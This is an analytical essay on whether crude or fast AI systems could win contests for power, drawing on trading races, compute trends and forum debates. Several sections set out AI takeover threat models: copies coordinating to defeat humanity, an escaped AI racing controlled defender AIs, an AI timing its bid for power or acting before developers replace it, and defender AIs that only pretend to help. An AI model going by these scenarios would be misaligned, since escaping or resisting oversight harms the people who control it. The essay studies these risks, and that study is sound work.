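High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. When a share price changes on one exchange, for example, the first trader to reach another exchange can still trade there at the old price. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured such races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using messages to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade. The data covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race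 to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

There was about one race a minute in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies. The most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The best model in the trading test by Kang and colleagues took 713 milliseconds, at least 70,000 times as long, so it would have had no chance in these races. The programs that win them are much simpler than language models.

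The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount a price can change. But races were so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues estimated the total at stake in share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses, which suggests that the fastest firms were mostly racing one another.

In *Risk and return in high-frequency trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues found that differences in relative speed explain large differences in performance among high-frequency trading firms. Firms that moved up the speed ranking by improving their equipment at the exchange did better afterwards. Speed helped them both to use short-lived information and to manage their risks.

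These profits are large for a few firms but small compared with the market. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or $50 per million dollars traded. The value of being first also depends on rules that somebody else may control. For example, an exchange could remove most of the advantage by collecting orders for a moment and matching them all together.

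### Preparing quick answers in advance

A slow, capable system can do much of its thinking before a contest starts. In *Program Distillation* (2026), Zheng, Ren and He had language models write small programs for 27 control tasks, such as balancing a pole. The best set, by Claude Opus 5, took 23 hours to write and scored 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1. The programs then ran through all the tests in 96 seconds on an ordinary processor. A small model that chose every action during the tests scored 0.239 and took about three days, even with a graphics card.

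The writers of these programs could practise on the tasks beforehand, which is not always possible in a conflict. Some games are also hard to play with a program written in advance. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that such programs worked well for crossing a busy road but less well for cooking with a partner whose behaviour kept changing.

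Another solution is to run a fast system and a slow one side by side. Wen and colleagues tested models in three games, scoring them from 0 to 1. Agents that had to answer at every step scored 0.89 on easy versions but 0.15 on hard ones. The scores of agents that planned at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per step shrank to an eighth. A combined agent, whose fast half could read the slow half's unfinished reasoning, fell only to 0.50 on the hard versions and 0.58 with the least time per step.

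Pan and colleagues instead let GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's mistakes and write instructions for Jev between games. This raised Jev's score from 13.51 to 24.19, although GPT-6.1-sol gave no help during play. As in speculative decoding, the better model gained speed by using a cruder one, but here it needed time to prepare.

### Which parts of a struggle for power reward speed

Speed is most likely to decide a contest when the situation changes before a careful decision is ready, modest skill is enough, and mistakes do little harm. A struggle for power includes many kinds of decisions. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay on reaction times in AI, notes that some decisions take time, such as which project to pursue at work, while others happen almost instantly, such as when to swerve a car.

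Some cyberattacks meet all these conditions. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program of only 376 bytes, infected most of the vulnerable servers on the internet in about ten minutes. It chose its targets at random, and a failed attempt did not set it back. No human team could have responded in time. But Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, and servers that had it were safe.

Defence against such attacks also has to be quick, but a program that disconnects a hospital's computers because of a false alarm may do more harm than the attack would have done. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots, which completed more than 90% of their tasks in a test whether or not the simulated world waited for them. When it didn't wait, they had 12.3 times as many collisions, and the share of tasks they finished without any safety problem fell from 19.8%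 to 0.7%. Speed matters in missile defence too, but a false alarm there could start a war.

In markets, the fastest trader profits when a price is briefly out of date. Speed is much less useful for judging which companies will succeed over the next ten years, because buying a second sooner does not make up for choosing the wrong company.

Long projects depend more on ability. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best fast decision models were about as accurate as quick general-purpose language models at single judgements, such as whether a message is a scam. On tasks with many steps, including web shopping and repairing software, four small decision models succeeded at most 3.1% of the time. The best general-purpose model in this test, Google's Gemma 4 31B, succeeded 32.9% of the time. It also answered without reasoning at length, so the difference came from the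 models' abilities rather than longer thinking.

Fast decisions help very little when building factories. Suppose one planner chooses a design in a second, another takes a week, and each factory then takes three years to build. The quick planner's factory opens a week earlier. If it produces 5% less because of a worse design, the other factory catches up in total output after about 20 weeks of operation.

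Alliances also take time to form, because the other side must consult its own people and decide whether to trust the offer. A foolish promise or a betrayal may damage the relationship for years. Being first can still matter, such as when only one company makes a vital part and will sign with only one customer. But a lead of hours or days usually decides such a race, so a careful AI that needs ten minutes to prepare an offer would hardly be at a disadvantage.

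A quick attack can sometimes decide a long competition. A program that takes over a factory's computers in minutes may gain control of a plant that took years to build, even if the program could never have designed it. The owners can recover if they have kept copies of their software offline and can still switch off the machines by hand. Without these preparations, they may lose the factory.

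## Crude AI against humans

Taking power over the world would require AI systems to succeed in many places at once, not only take over one factory. They could attempt this by force if there were enough of them. They could also gain power without a fight if people kept handing decisions to them.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they worked together. The example assumes a system, built around 2036, that can do anything a person could do while working remotely. Training it takes about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, and running one copy takes about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. When training ends, the developer can use the same amount of computation to run copies:

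10<sup>30</sup>/10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 317 million years

That is enough for some 300 million copies to work for a year. They would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one and equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could grow to billions by earning money to rent more computers and finding ways to run more copies on each. Karnofsky does not expect their lack of bodies to stop them, because they could recruit human allies and operate machines remotely.

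If the hardware allowed it, a developer could use the same computation to run fewer copies faster, such as 3 million at 100 times human speed. These copies would do no more work in total, but they could finish a ten-year project in about five weeks if no step involved waiting.

Karnofsky's AIs have ordinary human abilities, so they are not crude, but the calculation leaves a lot of room for inefficiency. If each copy needed 1,000 times as much computation to do the same work, the developer could still run more than 300,000 copies, which is more than the number of people Intel or Google employed. An inefficient training method would make the AI workforce larger, because the developer would have needed far more computers for training and could run far more copies on them afterwards. If the same system took only 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, that amount of computation would run just 32,000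 copies for a year.

Having more minds does less to make up for missing abilities. In the discussion of *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on how fast AI might improve itself, a critic remarked that 10,000 chickens would not make a superhuman mind, even with their brains wired together. Another participant thought that even a human-level AI running at 100 times normal speed would be only about as powerful as a team of 100 people. Someone replied that such an AI could copy itself onto more computers, and that the copies could trust one another more than any group of people can because they would know they shared the same goals.

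But copies also share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one negotiator will probably fool a million copies of it. In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, a post arguing against AI doom, a participant claimed that an agent would have to be close to the best in every important field to conquer the world, including engineering, research and running large organisations. That standard is probably too high, since copies can specialise and armies win wars without being the best at everything. Even so, copies can't specialise in something their design can't do at all.

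### Whether the first winner would barely qualify

How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!* quotes a remark from Bostrom's 2014 book that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". On this view, humans started one because they were the first species able to. The same reasoning suggests that the first AI able to take power may be barely able to, because developers will build less capable AI before more capable AI.

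The reasoning works for humans because civilisation developed much faster than brains evolved. People went from the first farms to the Moon in roughly 12,000 years, too little time for evolution to produce a cleverer species to overtake them. AI, however, may improve faster than any one system could take power. If a takeover took two years and developers released much better models every six months, a system that could barely win at the start would be obsolete before it finished, unless it stopped its developers or kept improving itself.

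A barely qualified winner is also more likely if each new model is only a small improvement on the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, estimates that effective training computation grows more than tenfold a year, about 4.5-fold from more computation and threefold from better methods. A developer that trained one new model a year could therefore overshoot the level needed to win by up to a factor of ten or so. With a new model every two months, each step would be only about 1.5-fold. It is hard to say how much ability a tenfold step adds. The increase from GPT-2, which wrote mostly meaningless text, to GPT-4, which could answer sophisticated questions about science and law, was roughly 100,000-fold to a million-fold.

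Forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself differ widely. *Why AI may not foom* considers an AI that matches all the world's AI researchers together and whose software is the product of 80 years of research. Each year it would add about one more year's progress, improving its software by 1.25%, so the software would take more than 50 years to become twice as good. This calculation holds hardware fixed, which AI companies have not done. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total research effort of AI systems is growing at least 25-fold a year, against about 4% for human researchers. It gives roughly even odds that AI work on software would then accelerate progress without more hardware.

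A system that could judge its own chances of success might also wait if it expected them to rise from 50% today to 90% after its next upgrade, unless it expected its developers to replace it first. A system that overestimated its chances might act much too early, and everyone else would learn of the danger from its failure.

How much skill an AI needs to take power also depends on its starting position. A weak chess player can beat a grandmaster who starts without a queen or rooks. Likewise, an AI that already runs power grids and banks would need less skill than one that had to break into them.

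### Power without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI does the work, that dependence weakens. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies might, like one funded by oil, have less reason to listen to its citizens.

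Competition would push people to hand decisions to machines. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer of them able to do the work later.

AI can outcompete people by being cheaper, even if it doesn't make better decisions, though much of the argument assumes that it eventually will. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI already produces many stories, songs and pictures because it is cheap and can suit each customer's taste, even though it can't always match the best human work.

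Suppose an insurer pays $20 for a person to assess a claim and 10 cents for a program to do it. The person gets 2% of claims wrong and the program 6%. If each mistake costs the insurer *L* dollars, the program is cheaper when:

0.10 + 0.06*L* < 20 + 0.02*L*

This is true whenever *L* is below about $498. If a mistake does $1,000 of harm but only $100 of it falls on the insurer, switching to the program saves the insurer about $16 per claim but raises the total cost, including harm to customers, by about $20. The worse system wins because the insurer chooses it and customers bear most of the harm from its mistakes.

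A dystopian story posted online takes this much further. A technology company buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of its architects with a chatbot. A developer uses it to design a block of flats, which has no boiler room and a permanent problem with mould. The design is so cheap that the developer still makes a larger profit than usual, while the tenants live with the faults. Other industries do the same until few experts are left to correct the machines, and an automated warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. The story's author considers this very unlikely, partly because the public would demand regulation long before then. But the scenario requires much less capable AI than most accounts of a takeover, and it could happen even if the AI had good aims.

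Faster hardware makes AI more expensive for people to supervise. A large model on the fastest hardware writes about 100 times as fast as a person reads. An office would need about 300 people working eight-hour shifts to read everything one copy writes around the clock. The office could instead check only a sample or have another AI check the output, but its staff would then know less about the decisions they were approving.

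Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe feedback loops in which each loss of control leads to another without resistance. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička writes that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Beliefs affect that decision, just as customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore cause serious conflict before any machine could govern.

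Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be hard because companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Neither paper measures which force is stronger. People are probably most likely to resist after a sudden, visible failure such as a plane crash. They may put up with a service that gets slightly worse each year while its price falls.

### What a faster mind still has to wait for

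An AI that can plan a power station in a minute must still wait for the concrete to set, and perhaps for a government permit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

According to the paper, a century of technological progress within a decade is nevertheless more likely than not. It estimates that this would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade, or perhaps ten times that to allow for slow experiments, and it conservatively forecasts an increase of about ten million-fold. Fast progress in some fields could make up for slow progress in others, and AI researchers could choose their experiments much more carefully. Bostrom made a related point in 2009, calling human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting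 factor" in the development of civilisation.

However, average progress is a poor measure of who would win a contest. An AI that needs a particular weapon or its own supply of chips gains little from a century of progress in pure mathematics. It has to wait for the slowest part of its plan, although it can look for a plan that avoids the wait.

Slow human institutions can delay an AI that needs their consent, but their slowness also weakens human defences. According to the same paper, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times its historical pace. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

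### Defenders with AI of their own

People could use their own AIs to defend themselves faster than humans can act. *The first super-intelligent AGI will be built by a team*, an online post, predicts that everyone will have thousands of weaker AIs by the time developers build one as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The new AI would be outnumbered 70 trillion to one. The post expects weaker AIs to be this common because few people will pay $100 an hour for an AI when another does the job 90% as well for pennies.

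The figure of 70 trillion AIs is far too high for existing hardware. If that many shared all the world's AI data centres, each would need more than a minute and a half to produce one token, even with a 2024 language model. But a defence could work with a far smaller advantage in numbers.

An AI used to defend humans would have to remain loyal to them. Cold Takes argues that a balance of power between companies and governments offers little protection if their AIs side with one another against humans. A company takes this risk when it guards its computers with copies of a model it distrusts.

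Defenders also benefit when attackers can't afford to fail. Suppose each attempt to seize power succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads people to discover the attacker and shut it down with probability *q*. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is:

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and defenders catch 20% of failures, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding before being caught, however quickly the attempts follow one another. If defenders catch only one failure in a thousand, the chance rises to 91%. Speed matters when the attacker can make many attempts before anyone responds. Automatic monitoring that reacts after the first few attempts would remove most of that advantage, even if people took days to decide what to do next.

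### Evidence from 2026

A large team of AIs can do a lot when conditions suit it. In August 2026, dozens of AI agents running an Anthropic model produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents worked largely autonomously for 11 days, writing 13 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems, nearly two a minute. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

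The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens. One agent writing 70 tokens a second would have needed 2.7 years, so most of the speed came from working in parallel. This fits the view in *Superintelligence 5*, taken from Bostrom's book, that groups of smaller minds are especially good at tasks that split into separate parts. Lean also rejected every invalid step, and a failed attempt used up only computation. The project is strong evidence that running many agents helps, but because the model was among the most capable in the world, it is weak evidence that crude designs could do the same.

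The evidence from AI research is more mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Years earlier, *Why AI may not foom* had used Amdahl's law to argue that a tool that speeds up one part of programming, such as looking through code, doesn't make a programmer any faster at choosing what to build or finding the causes of errors.

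People at Google also gave more optimistic accounts. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company's AI development was accelerating and that its models had started to help build their successors, according to the Chinese news report *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (凤凰网, 2026). In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called this help a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

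These statements could be consistent with the October finding. AI could do a large share of the work while each new improvement became harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Or the pace may have risen by late November. But executives have an interest in making their products look useful, so the measured rate of progress deserves more weight than their impressions.

### How crude a winner could be

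Speed alone is enough for tasks that a machine can retry without penalty and whose results it can check itself, such as searching a copy of a program for security flaws. Persuading a general to change sides takes more than speed, because a clumsy first approach may end in an arrest.

An AI that took power by force could be very inefficient if it had enough computers, and its aims could be terrible, but it would need a wide range of abilities. Chips and power stations depend on long supply chains, so an AI that wrecked the economy might run out of spare parts within months. It would have to keep people working for it or run the industries itself. A crude AI could therefore cause a catastrophe more easily than it could stay in charge afterwards. To do both, it would probably need to be roughly as capable as a competent human organisation in most fields.

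A system that gained power through adoption could be much cruder, because people would supply its electricity, correct its worst mistakes and enforce its decisions. Its power would last only as long as they kept doing so, but stopping might become difficult. A hospital can switch off a bad diagnostic program while it still employs doctors, but not ten years after dismissing them, even if everyone there agrees that the program is bad.

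## Crude AI against better-designed AI

The main objection to premise 3 in a contest between machines is that both sides can run on silicon, so its speed advantage over neurons favors neither side and only the difference in design remains. A system that needs 50 times as many steps as its rival to reach the same decision will take 50 times as long on the same machine.

The crude system might run on faster hardware, but AI machines differ in speed far less than chips differ from neurons. In 2026, the fastest commercial service for a leading model generated tokens about 11 times as fast as an ordinary one. That could make up for needing 10 times as many sequential steps, but not 50 times as many.

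To win, a crude design would therefore need some other advantage, such as a head start or more chips.

### Advantages a crude design could keep

Leading developers rarely have a long head start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. The ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the best model improved by about 0.55 units a year. The tenth-best model was therefore four or five months behind the best.

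If progress doubles in pace, a four-month lead amounts to eight months of progress at the old pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and concludes that AI has probably already doubled the company's pace. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In that case, better-designed systems might be unable to catch up with a crude one that began to improve itself four months earlier. But Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, so it is too early to assume that every leader's head start will grow this way.

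More chips are a more durable advantage, because a small company with a better idea can't match the computing budgets of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

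Chips also help their owner find better designs, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that less than half of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from AI itself, whereas METR estimated 80%. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in software depends on research labour *L* and research computation *C*:

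progress ∝ *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>

With equal labour, a developer with 100 times the computation would improve its software about 8 times as fast (100<sup>0.45</sup>). Its rival would need about 43 times as much labour to keep up. These exponents reflect only one way to model research, and they may not hold across a hundredfold gap. Still, a developer with a crude design and most of the world's chips would be well placed to improve that design.

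A better design may also run badly on existing chips, a danger Hooker called the hardware lottery. In the discussion of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the engineer who works on AI chips predicted that future chips would run irregularly connected networks about 100 times as fast on the same amount of silicon. Some new designs might be useless on current chips and run thousands of times faster on chips made for them. A critic replied that people adapt algorithms to chips because they invent algorithms more slowly than they make new chips. An AI that did software research much faster could adapt a better design to old hardware. The engineer objected that a search restricted to a few kinds of chip might miss the best designs. Even if the engineer is right, a crude design would keep this advantage only until somebody made chips suited to the better design, which usually takes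 a few years.

Safety measures can slow a better-designed rival by delaying its release. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and not cross a limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A developer outside the agreement would not have to wait. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model of given ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a three-month wait would put a developer behind by a factor of about 1.6 in training efficiency, which a modest advantage in chips could offset.

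Other measures increase the computation needed for every answer. The easily inspected models that Gao and colleagues trained needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones. If better methods reduced the computation needed sixfold each year, it would take 2.6 to 3.9 years to offset this. A developer who insisted on such a model would have little chance against a careless rival with equal hardware. However, a system that nobody has checked may damage its developer's business or ignore the developer's orders. An AI acting for itself could face the same problems from copies it had changed without testing.

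### Better minds on slower hardware

A crude AI keeps the speed advantage of silicon over neurons if the better design can't run on silicon. An enhanced human, for example, might reason much better than a crude AI but would still think with neurons. Such a person would also take about twenty years to grow up, and nobody could copy them.

In a discussion of *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, a post from the time of GPT-3, one participant suggested connecting human brains to computers and training an AI to find signals that help the people solve problems together. The participant expected this to be easier than building an AI from scratch, because a brain already has general ways of processing information. A critic answered that 100 connected brains might do no better than the same 100 people talking. The critic also compared the proposal to hitching a cart to a horse,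 which is easier than inventing an engine, although building a modern car is easier than making a horse that fast.

The connected brains could also acquire bad aims. In a scenario the same participant was writing, companies first use brain implants to treat depression and then to make employees more devoted to their work. The AI behind the implants learns to maximise profit and gradually removes behaviour that does not contribute to it. The resulting organisation would be more capable than a group of ordinary people, but not better in the way that matters most to its members.

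A brain emulation is software, so it could use faster chips and copy itself, but it might need a great deal of computation. If a faithful emulation took 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second, about a thousand times the middle estimate for the brain's own activity, the computers that ran one person at normal speed could instead run a language model. At 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per token, they would produce a million tokens a second, enough for about 14,000 copies writing 70 tokens a second each. A crude AI could then outcompete the emulation by running more copies, at least on tasks that suit large teams.

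This disadvantage may shrink. Programmers could leave out parts of the simulation that don't affect its conclusions, or calculate them less precisely. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Computing Overhang* calls it very unlikely that the brain's algorithms are the most efficient ones for AI, because they evolved without a plan and were not shaped for computers. An emulation that understood its own workings might therefore find a way to do the same thinking with less computation, if it had enough time before the crude AI won.

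### How long a lead in computing lasts

Ho and colleagues derived the sixfold figure from an equation relating a model's ability *A* to the computation *F* used in training:

*A* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much ability rises with extra computation, and *b* measures how good the training method is. The researchers estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Each year's better methods therefore divided the computation needed for a given ability by:

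e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

A developer with 100 times as much computing power as its rival could lose that lead in *t* years, where:

6<sup>*t*</sup> = 100, so *t* = log 100 / log 6 ≈ 2.6

This holds only if the leader adopts none of the improvements and both sides' computing power grows equally fast. The table shows how much those conditions matter, using the growth rates of spending at Anthropic and OpenAI as rough guides to how fast a developer's computing power might grow.

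| Leader, starting with 100 times the computing power | Rival, improving its methods sixfold a year | Time for the rival to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods, no new chips | No new chips | 2.6 years |
| Old methods, computing grows fourfold a year | Computing grows threefold a year | 3.1 years |
| Old methods, computing grows fourfold a year | No new chips | 11 years |
| Adopts each improvement a year late, no new chips | No new chips | Never |

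In the last case, the rival's methods are never more than six times as efficient as the leader's, so the leader keeps an effective advantage of about 17-fold. The leader would lose its lead only if it copied every improvement more than 2.6 years late. Researchers publish many of their methods and move between companies, so a delay that long is unlikely unless the leader can't recognise a good idea or its design can't accommodate one.

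The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. The central figure was 4, 5 or 20, depending on which group of Meta's models Ho and colleagues used to estimate *k*, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold. A hundredfold lead would last 3.3 years at fourfold a year and 1.5 years at twentyfold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, they got about ninefold. They also left out distilled models, which learn from the output of other models, because the computation used to train them can be misleading.

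The equation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which this is false. A network that uses only some of its parts for each token might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network when training takes 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, but four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. A leader that adopted the method would then gain much more from it than a rival with few chips. The rival might not even discover how well the method works at large scale, because its experiments would be too small.

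Prices have fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests covering mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

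If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same score would cost a hundredth as much after 1.8 years. But this is the price of running a model, while Ho and colleagues estimated the computation needed to train one, and price depends on more than the quality of a design. Roodman and Bye estimated that prices fell six times as fast as those for computing in general. If they were comparing growth rates, the price of computing itself fell about 1.5-fold a year, which explains a small part of the drop. Competition explains some of the rest. Prices fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a score was new but only 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because companies could briefly charge extra for an ability no one else offered. A reader added that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so customers may be paying less than the service costs. Another pointed out that the figures leave out the cost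 of failed attempts and of people checking the results.

Falling prices also mean that a crude AI can't count on being the cheapest. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, observes that the developers of the best models are also making each older level of performance cheaper. A business that wants a merely adequate AI can increasingly buy one from them.

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic's supporting evidence, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), is that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. About 25,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could do that much computation in four months. On the figures from Ho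 and colleagues, better methods account for a little over half of the yearly gain at the frontier (0.297 out of 0.55 units), a large share but less than "dominated" suggests.

Anthropic may not be typical. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says he believes the company trains more efficiently than others, though he can't see their data. He also says that computation remains an important foundation for AI research.

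In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) worried about the figures because they suggest that a group with far fewer chips than the leaders could soon train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that the figures cover most Claude models but perhaps not the strongest. If training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and newer methods were three times as efficient, as Nesov guesses, matching it would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a rival would still need about a third as many chips.

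### Whether a clever system can beat one with a million times the computing power

The engineer in the discussion of Erdil's post made a much stronger claim for computing power, arguing that an AI that escaped onto ordinary computers would run so slowly as to be "effectively dead", because "military" AIs working for humans would have the fast, specialised hardware. These AIs could be simple systems that people understood and controlled. Even with a better design, the escaped AI couldn't be much more intelligent than them with a millionth of the computing power.

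A critic answered that the military AI might not understand some trick the escaped AI used, and would then fail repeatedly and very fast. Its safety rules might be too strict to let it act, or it might only pretend to help. People might also delay it to check its aims, so that the escaped AI acted first.

The engineer then said the argument depends on the assumption that more sophisticated architectures bring diminishing returns. In experiments with language models, small changes to the architecture had mattered less than the size of the model and the amount of training data. Even networks quite unlike the Transformer had shown similar abilities.

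The critic accepted this evidence that people can't easily improve language models with small changes, but thought it covered too few designs. A fundamentally different design might still be much better, and the brain's ability to learn from less data suggests that one exists. GPT-2, for example, was trained on a great deal of arithmetic but still couldn't add reliably. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning that considers every possible program and gives more weight to short ones, would treat addition as a leading explanation after a couple of examples. However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so the example is weak evidence of what a learner with few chips could achieve.

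Much of the dispute depends on what counts as design, because better training can greatly improve a model even if its network hardly changes. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The company attributes such gains to reinforcement learning in the second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic tested the models under differing conditions, so small differences in score are unreliable, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

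Other evidence supports the engineer. METR estimates that since the start of 2026, OpenAI's models have been getting better at predicting text four to ten times as fast as they did in 2022–2025, but improvement in their measured abilities has not sped up as much. Some kinds of improvement may therefore bring diminishing returns while others do not, and researchers disagree about what the difference means.

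At the sixfold rate, making up for a millionfold disadvantage would take about 7.7 years of progress. An escaped AI would need a design nearly eight years ahead of everyone else's, and would have to find it with very little hardware for experiments. The engineer is therefore probably right about a system that escapes today with a modest improvement. The critic's case is much stronger if the hardware gap is only a hundredfold, or if the contest depends on an idea that the larger system can't find at any speed.

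### Chips waiting for a better design

A hardware overhang exists when there is already enough computing power to run a newly found design at great scale. According to *Computing Overhang*, this usually happens because earlier algorithms made poor use of the hardware. A large project can always use more chips by searching further ahead or processing more data, as chess programs did, but this is unlikely to be the best use of them.

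Plentiful chips help the crude design first, because it is the only one available. With more chips, it can make more attempts, run more copies, and perhaps reach a level of ability it couldn't reach on a smaller machine. But the same chips would also increase the power of any better design found later. If the new design needs a thousandth of the computation to train, a cluster that spent 90 days training the old system could train an equally capable one in a little over two hours, provided the work divides well among the chips. If it also needs a thousandth of the computation to run, the cluster could then run a thousand times as many copies of the new system as it could of the old one.

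A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* described a similar pattern, in which the curves showing how two methods improve with more computation often cross but do not keep crossing back and forth. A method that benefits less from each additional chip therefore eventually falls behind for good. A new design with a higher *k* in the equation from Ho and colleagues fits this pattern, since it might lose to the crude design on a small computer but win by a large margin on a big one.

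The post on algorithmic overhang predicts a sudden change of this kind. It argues that AI mainly lacks theoretical insight into how mammals' brains learn, and that existing algorithms would not reach human level on any amount of hardware. It gives a more than 50% chance that a new algorithm based on that insight would run well enough on ordinary chips for a start-up to build a superintelligence. A commenter thought it more likely that old algorithms with more hardware and new algorithms on old hardware would both work. The estimates from Ho and colleagues fit the commenter's view better, since more computation and better methods both contributed to progress after GPT-3.

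A better design benefits from a hardware overhang only if it can use the chips. A start-up with a better design might be able to rent them while a crude AI is still competing with others for customers. Once the crude AI controls most of the data centres, it can refuse to run the new design, and the overhang then strengthens the crude AI. The new design could still win if an AI built on it stole access to the chips, or if the crude AI adopted the design.

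### Whether a crude winner would stay crude

A crude AI that had taken power would have many chips and no serious rivals, so it could look for a better design. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* expected such a system to improve itself. If it did, premise 4 would be false of its architecture. But a redesign is risky for a system with goals for what happens afterwards, because its successor might have different aims.

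Let the current design achieve one unit of whatever the winner values. A successor would achieve *g* units if it had the same aims and nothing if it didn't. If the chance that it has the same aims is *s*, the winner gains on average from replacing itself when:

*s* × *g* > 1

A successor that achieved ten times as much would be worth the risk at any *s* above 10%, while one that achieved only 5% more would need an *s* of at least 95%. A winner that wants to fill the galaxy with factories is probably in the first case, since better engineering could increase its output enormously. A winner that only wants to keep a particular government in office might be in the second, because it already has nearly everything it wants. It might also refuse any gamble that could cost it everything, even one that was favourable on average.

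An AI that expects rivals to defeat it unless it improves has much less to lose from a redesign, so it may take risks during the contest that it would refuse afterwards. A crude architecture would therefore be most likely to last if its owner won early and securely.

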